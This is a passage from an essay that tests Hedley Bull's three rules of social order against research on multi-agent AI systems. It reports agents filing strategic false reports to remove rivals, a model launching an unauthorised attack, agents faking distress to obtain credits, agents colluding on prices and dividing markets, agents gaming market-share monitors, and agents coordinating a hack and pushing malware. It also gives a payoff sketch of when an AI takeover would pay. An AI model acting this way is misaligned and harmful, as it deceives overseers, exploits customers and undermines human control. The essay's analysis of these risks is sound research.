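The cheating host followed a script, but Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that agents can discover the same trick on their own. They simulated three kinds of competition: advertisers seeking votes for their posts, chatbots seeking users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. Each competition had its own norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest arrangement a report immediately removed its target from the competition.

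Half the agents in each population were bad. The researchers instructed some to be bad and made others bad by training a model on harmful medical advice and insecure code, which were unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. The agents trained this way broke the norms much more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. They also filed many false reports, and only they reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

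In the lake simulation, the badly trained agents mostly told the truth. An advertiser gains from removing any rival, honest or not, but a fishing firm gains most from removing whoever is emptying the lake. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign that the false reports were strategic.

Having a small model check each report helped in all twelve combinations of competition and bad agent, but an agent could keep filing false reports without penalty. Removing any agent that filed a false report prevented this, but it also removed honest agents that made mistakes. This rule was often the best arrangement when the bad agents were explicitly told to abuse reporting. Among chatbots with badly trained rivals, it did worse than removing agents at random.

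The most reliable arrangement gave every agent a reputation based on its past reports. In a basic version, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). Newcomers start at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. An agent that files ten valid reports and ten false ones has a reputation of 12/23, or 0.52, so it can mix lies with true reports and remain fairly credible.

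Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6, and the third as 9, ten of them count as 165. The same agent's reputation is then 12/178, or about 0.07, and it would take ten reports from such agents to trigger one check. An honest agent with ten valid reports and one mistake still has a reputation of 0.75. This weighting ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

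Unlike the penalties that Anchor ignored, the reputation system doesn't depend on offenders fearing anything, so it would work even on an agent that enjoys conflict. An agent that files a false report isn't removed, but its reports gradually stop being a threat to others. Bad agents are removed when others' reports against them hold up. The system would work poorly where an offender can return under a new name, since newcomers start with a reputation of 2/3. It also relies on a model to check reports, and an offender could try to deceive that model directly, which Ye and Steinhardt did not test.

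### Rules that nobody can break

Bull remarked that a rule nobody could break would be pointless. By that standard, the software that refused every punch didn't enforce a rule against punching, because it made punching impossible in the town.

A chess website doesn't let players move a bishop like a rook, so they need no norm against it. The software achieves everything the rule was for, and players don't have to trust one another to follow it. On a physical board, players can make illegal moves by mistake or on purpose, so tournaments have arbiters and penalties.

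Where software prevents an act, the agents therefore don't need a norm against it. But whoever writes the software can grant exceptions. The cheating host broke a rule for hosts rather than agents, that they apply the same checks to everybody, and software on the host's own computers couldn't enforce it. Prevention therefore shifts the need for a rule from the agents to the people who run the platform. This is often a good trade, because there are fewer such people, they act more slowly, and they can be taken to court.

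Preventing violations also requires a programmer to interpret the rule in advance, for cases nobody has seen, whereas a judge interprets it after a case has happened. Software that blocks every attempt to disable another agent would also stop a hospital's security program from disconnecting an infected agent. The programmer can add an exception for hospitals, but attackers will then try to pass as hospitals.

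### Training as a substitute

Bull allowed that conditioning might produce order without rules, if people behaved in the right way without thinking about it. This was a theoretical possibility for humans, but it fairly describes what developers attempt with AI agents, and it partly works. The Claude agents committed no crimes in a town where crime went unpunished. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study that replayed an incident in which a model under test at the UK's AI Security Institute launched an unauthorised attack. The model from the incident began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

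Training can also undo restraint. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents were trained on harmful medical advice, and this was enough to make them frame their competitors. A trader who meets an agent can't see how it was trained, and its owner may have trained it further recently. An enforced public rule gives the trader something to rely on regardless of how the agent was trained.

It is also hard to tell what training has taught the agents. In their own town, the Claude agents never used the tool for stealing credits, but some tried to get credits by pretending to be dying. Perhaps they had learned to avoid actions labeled as crimes but had not learned to respect one another's possessions. Or they may have understood the rules and concluded that a false plea broke none of them, since the published instructions don't mention lying. A better test would offer agents a way to take credits that has a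 harmless name and breaks no stated rule.

People also acquire their respect for rules through upbringing, so training can be a way of legitimising norms rather than an alternative to them. An agent that has learned a rule, and not only a habit, can apply it to a new case, object when another agent breaks it, and recognise a justified exception. By Bull's definitions, a population with only good habits could have order, because its conduct would sustain the basic goals, but it wouldn't be a society, because its members wouldn't regard themselves as bound by any rules.

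### Breaches that code can't define

Software can block a punch in the simulated town because a punch there is a particular command. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' system can detect which tool an agent used, on whom, and how often, but not whether a message misleads the agent that reads it. The researchers leave such harms to training and monitoring.

A language model can read the message but may misjudge it. Akkil and colleagues used a classifier that flagged 81 statements as deceptive across the five towns. They checked these against the records and confirmed 39 as lies. Another 11 belonged to experiments in which agents had agreed to spread false claims and see who believed them. Fourteen were not deceptive, and they could not check the other 17. Some of the 14 were true accusations of theft and arson. If the towns had automatically punished every flagged statement, they would have punished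 victims for reporting crimes.

Design can still reduce the problem. Akkil and colleagues could identify the false pleas because the ledger recorded every agent's balance. If the town had shown the sender's balance beside each plea, the other agents could have seen which pleas were false. Similarly, a marketplace can confirm that a seller has the oak it advertises if someone has counted the seller's stock.

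Bad faith is harder to deal with, because every step may be honest. Suppose Hale's agent promises Moran's agent first refusal on any oak it sells in March. On 1 March it offers Moran some oak planks at five times the market price, Moran declines, and the next day Hale's agent sells them to somebody else at the normal price. It has told no lies and made the offer it promised. A program that checks whether an offer went out before the sale would not flag this one. The programmer could add a test that compares the two prices, but then Hale's agent could offer a fair price at three in the morning with ten minutes to reply. A judge would easily recognize both offers as bad faith.

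## What can go wrong while all three rules are kept

When Hale's agent offers oak at five times the market price, it keeps its promise only technically, and Moran can complain. Suppose the two agents instead agree on a high price for the tables that both firms sell, and each fully honours the agreement. Neither firm has reason to complain, but their customers, who had no part in the agreement, pay more. Agents may need all three of Bull's rules, but they can still do this kind of harm while keeping them.

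### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents that share a goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other.
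- Collusion: agents cooperate where they ought to compete, usually in secret and at somebody else's expense.

Bull's rules mainly address conflict. Fighting, cheating and stealing all waste things that the parties could have divided between them.

The rules do little to prevent miscoordination, because agents with the same goal have no reason to attack or rob one another. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The drivers needed a shared convention, and either side of the road would have worked. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve most such problems, except where agents have to act in a split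 second.

Collusion is a more serious problem for Bull's list, because following the rules can make it easier. A cartel lasts only as long as its members keep their promises to each other.

### A cartel that breaks no rule

Anthropic tested this with a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they could buy wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If one seller charges 15, another can charge 14.99 and take all the customers, so prices should fall to barely above 10.

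Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic also counts the price-matching as collusion, but it is much weaker evidence than the agreed minimum prices. Competing sellers with the same costs also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic does not report how far prices rose above 10 or how many times it ran the game. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two similar cases with three agents that could communicate. In one, they fixed prices from the start. In the other, one agent would try a higher price and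 the others would follow, so the price climbed step by step.

No agent in such a cartel disables another or takes what another holds. Customers pay willingly, although they would have paid less in a competitive market. Every member keeps its agreement, and a member that undercut the others would break Bull's second rule.

Price-fixing is illegal, and marketplaces can forbid it in the terms that agents accept. A defender of Bull could point out that an agent that fixed prices would then break its agreement with the marketplace, and so break one of the three rules. But this depends on the ban, and nothing in the three rules requires anyone to adopt one. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale might prefer not to adopt one.

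### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude without agreeing on anything. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two instances of the same model each run a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that Hale can make a table for €40 and a chair for €50, and that Moran's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is €100 minus half a euro for every unit of it that the two firms put on the market.

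If each firm chooses the quantities that are best for it, given what the other is making, both firms make both products. If they divide the market, Hale makes only tables and Moran only chairs:

| Per round | Both make both | Market divided |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73 | 60 |
| Price | €63 | €70 |
| Profit of the two firms together | €2,889 | €3,600 |
| Buyers' gain | €2,689 | €1,800 |

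The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. Dividing the market costs them a third of this gain, and most of what they lose goes to the firms.

Moran could earn an extra €200 in one round by also making 20 tables. But if Hale responded by making chairs, and both firms went back to competing, Moran would lose €356 in every later round. By the same kind of calculation as for promises, it pays Moran to stay out of tables as long as a euro in the next round is worth at least 36 cents now, so even a rather impatient firm would stay out.

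Lin and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit but didn't tell them there would be 50 rounds. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw the results of the last 15 rounds and could leave notes for themselves. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with all of one market, and buyers got only 73 per cent of what they would have gained under competition. Agents never re-entered a market they had left. They divided the market even when the two costs were 49 and 50. Many of the six models could divide the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

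Dividing markets this way looks very much like following Bull's third rule. Each firm treats one market as its territory and stays out of the other's, much as sovereign states respect one another's jurisdiction. The convention that whoever holds something keeps it prevents wasteful fights over a processor, but here it prevents useful competition for customers.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with newer models and tested two remedies. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each arrangement. They classed collusion as severe if the firms specialised, or dominated single products, far more than competing firms would.

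With no remedy, 50 per cent of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions lowered this only to 44 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. In the third arrangement, a program watched the market, issued warnings, and then took 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, rising to all of it for repeated offences. Severe collusion fell to 6 per cent of runs.

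In the furniture example, each firm gains €356 a round by dividing the market, and the lowest fine would be €630. That fine would remove the motive to divide the market if the program imposed it in at least 57 per cent of rounds. Fines were frequent in the experiment, with 427 in 90 runs, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

The success may be smaller than it looks, because the program that imposed the fines and the researchers' measure of collusion were both based largely on market shares and specialisation. Two agents could satisfy both by selling a few more units in each other's markets while keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

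Collusion may also be less stable than these results suggest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents raised prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level, but a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised them only about 10 per cent. Language models paired with an older kind of learning program did not reach lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds, because the older program could not interpret their cooperative pricing. Mixing models from different companies doesn't seem to reduce collusion much, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones.

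The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from simpler programs. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 9 per cent in places with more than one station and by 28 per cent in places with exactly two.

### Draining what nobody owns

Agents can also keep every rule and still ruin themselves. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided privately how much to catch, then saw one another's catches and talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, so each agent could safely catch 10 tons a month.

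Suppose each agent catches 12 tons a month instead. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which doubles to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which doubles to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but catch only 40, which empties the lake. No agent has used force, broken a promise, or taken fish that another agent had already caught.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most never made the resource last the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs. That fell to 33 per cent after a newcomer joined that pursued only its own profit. Those models are now old, but newer ones have failed at a harder version of the task.

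In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each managed electricity for one user, who had a surplus by day and needed power at night. They could store power privately, add to a shared reserve, draw on it, or cut their own demand. The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly once it was badly depleted. When the agents' total needs did not exceed its fastest refill rate, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) preserved the reserve. When needs were 10 or 20 per cent higher, all three drained it.

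The researchers calculated that four selfish planners would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The failure therefore doesn't fit the usual explanation, that overuse is rational for each user but bad for the group. The agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future, although they were told to keep their own power supply going. They also couldn't talk to each other, which probably increased overuse. In Piatti and colleagues' simulations, communication reduced it by 21 per cent.

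Agents that reason alike can also waste a shared resource by avoiding it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the empty road and averaged 44 minutes per trip, while the agents averaged 80.

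If the five agents sharing the lake divided the sustainable catch into quotas of 10 tons each, overfishing would become a kind of theft, which Bull's third rule would cover. Quotas work in some real fisheries. But the three rules require agents only to respect existing holdings, not to create new ones. Somebody also has to work out the sustainable catch, watch the boats and adjust the quotas after a bad year. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities could manage fisheries and pastures for generations by monitoring one another and punishing repeated breaches more severely than first ones.

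Some simulations now include such institutions. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents vote on a limit and can punish each other at a loss to themselves. In a preliminary version with simple rule-following programs, cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off. That result is also a reason not to rely on a few considerate agents. Reid and colleagues point out that others soon take whatever a restrained agent leaves, and conclude that the shared system has to enforce the limits.

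Overuse at least hurts the agents' own principals, so those principals have a reason to support a limit. A cartel's members have no such reason, because outsiders bear the loss.

### Order among agents and order among people

Bull faced a similar problem with states. He distinguished international order, which sustains the basic goals of the society of states, from world order, which sustains the basic goals of social life for humanity as a whole. He held that world order is morally prior because states are groupings that people form and dissolve, while individual people are the ultimate members of the society of all mankind. In his view, order among states has value only if it contributes to order among people.

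Governments can keep all three rules with one another while people under their rule suffer. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The governments largely recognised one another's claims and avoided fighting each other over them, while people in the Congo died in huge numbers under forced labour. Bull also described a "conspiracy of silence" in which governments that recognise one another's jurisdiction ignore how each treats its own citizens.

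The same distinction applies to agents. Order among them has value if it serves the people they affect, including people who have no agent. Bull's argument is perhaps even stronger for agents than for states, because agents exist to do things for people. The argument would need to change if agents turned out to have interests that matter morally in their own right. They would then belong to the wider society whose order comes first, but people would still count.

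Agents can cooperate very well while harming people outside their group. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware.

### Answerability as a fourth norm

A norm that protected people outside the arrangement would have to make agents answerable to human principals and to law. An agent is answerable if people can find out what it did and for whom, can stop or correct it, and can make somebody compensate those it harms. An agreement with other agents must not override any of these requirements.

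The norm has to make agents answerable to both their principals and the law. If agents answered only to their principals, Hale's agent could fix the price of tables with Hale's approval. If they answered only to the law, they could ignore their principals' wishes wherever the law was silent. The instances that settled a dispute by tournament ignored their users in this way. The two can also conflict, since a principal may order something illegal and a government may demand something monstrous. Answerability rules out the agents deciding such a case privately among themselves, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

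Testing each agent separately would not be enough to enforce this norm. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, argue that agents can each pass every test alone and still drift into collusion when they interact. Each agent does what its principal asked, and the harm appears only in the market as a whole. Somebody must therefore be able to inspect dealings between different firms' agents, which no single principal can do.

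Answerability is probably not a norm among agents in the way that Bull's three rules are. Agents that keep those rules benefit when others keep them too, but a member of a cartel gains nothing when another member is open with the authorities, and may lose a great deal. A population of agents could meet all its own needs without ever developing a norm of answerability.

Most of the evidence suggests that people have to impose the right behaviour on agents. The written ban on collusion barely worked, but fines were effective. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, refusing harmful actions worked even on an agent that punishment did not change. But some instances in Anthropic's turf war stopped and asked for a human without anybody forcing them to, so training can produce at least some of the right behaviour.

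An imposed condition can also give agents a reason to police one another. American and European competition authorities do not fine the first cartel member to confess. Every member then has a motive to report first, and so a reason to distrust any offer to fix prices. The same policy might make agents report one another. Identical agents, though, might all confess in the same second or all stay silent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time.

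Agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that has no identifiable principal. This would make answerability part of the membership principle, since an agent that answered to nobody would not count as a member. States have done something similar by making recognition of a new government depend on how it treats its people. But agents would gain from refusing only if dealing with such agents was risky for them. If it was bad only for the public, people would have to require the refusal by law.

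### Peace through rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also helped write *How to Count AIs*, start from the possibility that people can't keep advanced AI systems answerable. They propose giving such systems the legal rights to make contracts, hold property, and sue in tort, which means claiming compensation for wrongful harm. These rights are meant to protect humans, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

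It assumes that the AI systems have goals of their own that conflict with ours, that each side can seriously harm the other, and that both sides act strategically. It also assumes that an AI system is property under present law, so it has nothing to gain by keeping the peace and may be shut down or retrained at any time.

On these premises, humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side is safer if it attacks first, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. A promise of peace doesn't help, because neither side can trust the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would help much either, since humans could take it back. Contracts give both sides a reason not to attack. If AI systems and people constantly make small deals that benefit both, either side would lose future gains by starting a conflict. Property rights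 let AI systems keep what they earn, and tort law gives both sides a remedy short of war.

The argument turns a single encounter into a repeated one, and the earlier payoffs show what it requires. Suppose peace is worth 3 points a round and a surprise attack is worth 5 points at once. In the earlier calculation, a cheat got only 1 point a round after that because its victim stopped cooperating. A successful attack on humanity would leave nobody to stop cooperating. Suppose the AI systems could then get *w* points a round by running everything themselves. With a discount factor of *d*, attacking is worth 5 + *wd*/(1 − *d*), and peace is worth 3/(1 − *d*). If *w* is 2, peace is better as long as *d* is at least two thirds. If *w* is 3 or more, attacking is better however patient the AI systems are.

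Peace would be more attractive to AI systems if the attack might fail. But the bargain still depends on people having something to offer that the systems could not get more easily by taking over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise an objection that applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, though they mention neither author. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they doubt that AI systems will form a society at all, because one might dominate the rest, or several might build a joint successor. Even if a society forms, its members could agree to respect one another's property and leave humans out.

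An AI system could take human property without getting a reputation for theft. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a farmer, whom nobody would call a thief for taking a hen's eggs. They also expect AI systems to verify that they can trust each other by inspecting each other's minds, which humans could not do. They think legal rights on paper would protect us no more than a law giving a city to its mice would keep the mice in charge.

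This objection applies strongly to Bull's theory. At the Berlin Conference, Europeans kept rules among themselves that did not protect Africans. On Hart's account, people accept mutual restraint partly because they are roughly equal in power. If AI systems became far more powerful than people, that reason would no longer apply to the AI systems.

A standard reply from economics is that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than any typist, for example, may still hire one to save time for legal work. But this shows only that trade is better than no trade. Typists need land for food and housing, and a powerful enough trading partner might prefer to take that land instead of trading.

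A better reply is that AI systems would also be unequal, and newer ones would keep overtaking older ones. An AI system that helped cancel the property rights of everyone too weak to resist would set a precedent that stronger systems could later use against it. It could try to limit the precedent to humans, but it couldn't be sure that its successors would keep to that limit. If human and AI property also depended on the same courts, banks and registers, cancelling human property rights would put AI property at risk too.

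This gives AI systems some reason to include people, provided there are many systems and none is secure. That reason disappears if one system dominates or if the systems merge, as Yudkowsky and Soares think they might. Their point about inspecting minds is more speculative, though AI systems might learn to inspect minds before we do.

Salib and Goldstein's bargain is most believable while each side can still hurt the other. During that period people can also protect themselves in other ways, such as switching a system off, and giving AI systems property rights they can enforce against humans would weaken some of these protections. A system with its own money could rent computers beyond its former owner's reach. Tort liability would help make systems answerable, since a system with property can pay for the harm it does.

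### Sixteen institutions instead of three rules

If three rules leave so much out, a longer list might be better. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, takes one from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every viable society has to do four things: obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together, and preserve its values. Each of these tasks has the same four tasks within it, which makes sixteen institutions:

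- The economy covers investment, production, entrepreneurship and economic commitments.
- Politics covers administration, executive action, legislation and legitimate authority.
- The community covers the allocation of interests, citizenship and enforcement, courts, and basic norms.
- The keeping of values covers education, kinship and socialisation, morality, and ultimate cultural beliefs.

Ruan divides each institution into four again and uses the resulting 64 items to assess OpenClaw, an open system of agents that people run independently across the internet. At most about 12 of the items (19 per cent) were present. OpenClaw had a good deal of technical infrastructure but almost no active government, and nothing connected its institutions to one another.

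The long list covers problems that Bull's three rules miss. It includes courts that could recognise bad faith, and it places human values above economic activity, so a cartel that harmed the public would conflict with the design. Ruan's stated aim is for people to keep meaningful oversight of the agents. Bull's rules include nothing similar, because he was asking what any society needs to exist.

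It is much harder to show that each of the 64 items is necessary. OpenClaw lacked most of them and still had more than two million monthly users. Ruan concludes that OpenClaw is not yet a social system in Parsons's full sense, but this excludes the counterexample by definition, and Bull's word "elementary" was so hard to test for the same reason. Ruan also concedes that Parsons assumed societies tend towards integration, while some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around. The list is therefore a specification for designers and does not predict how agents will behave.

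Bull's short list is easier to refute than a long one, since a single population that lasted without one of the rules would count against it. It is also easier to use. The owner of a small marketplace can check in an afternoon whether agents there are able to attack, cheat or rob one another, but would struggle to check for kinship and socialisation. However, the same check would have found nothing wrong in Anthropic's pricing game.
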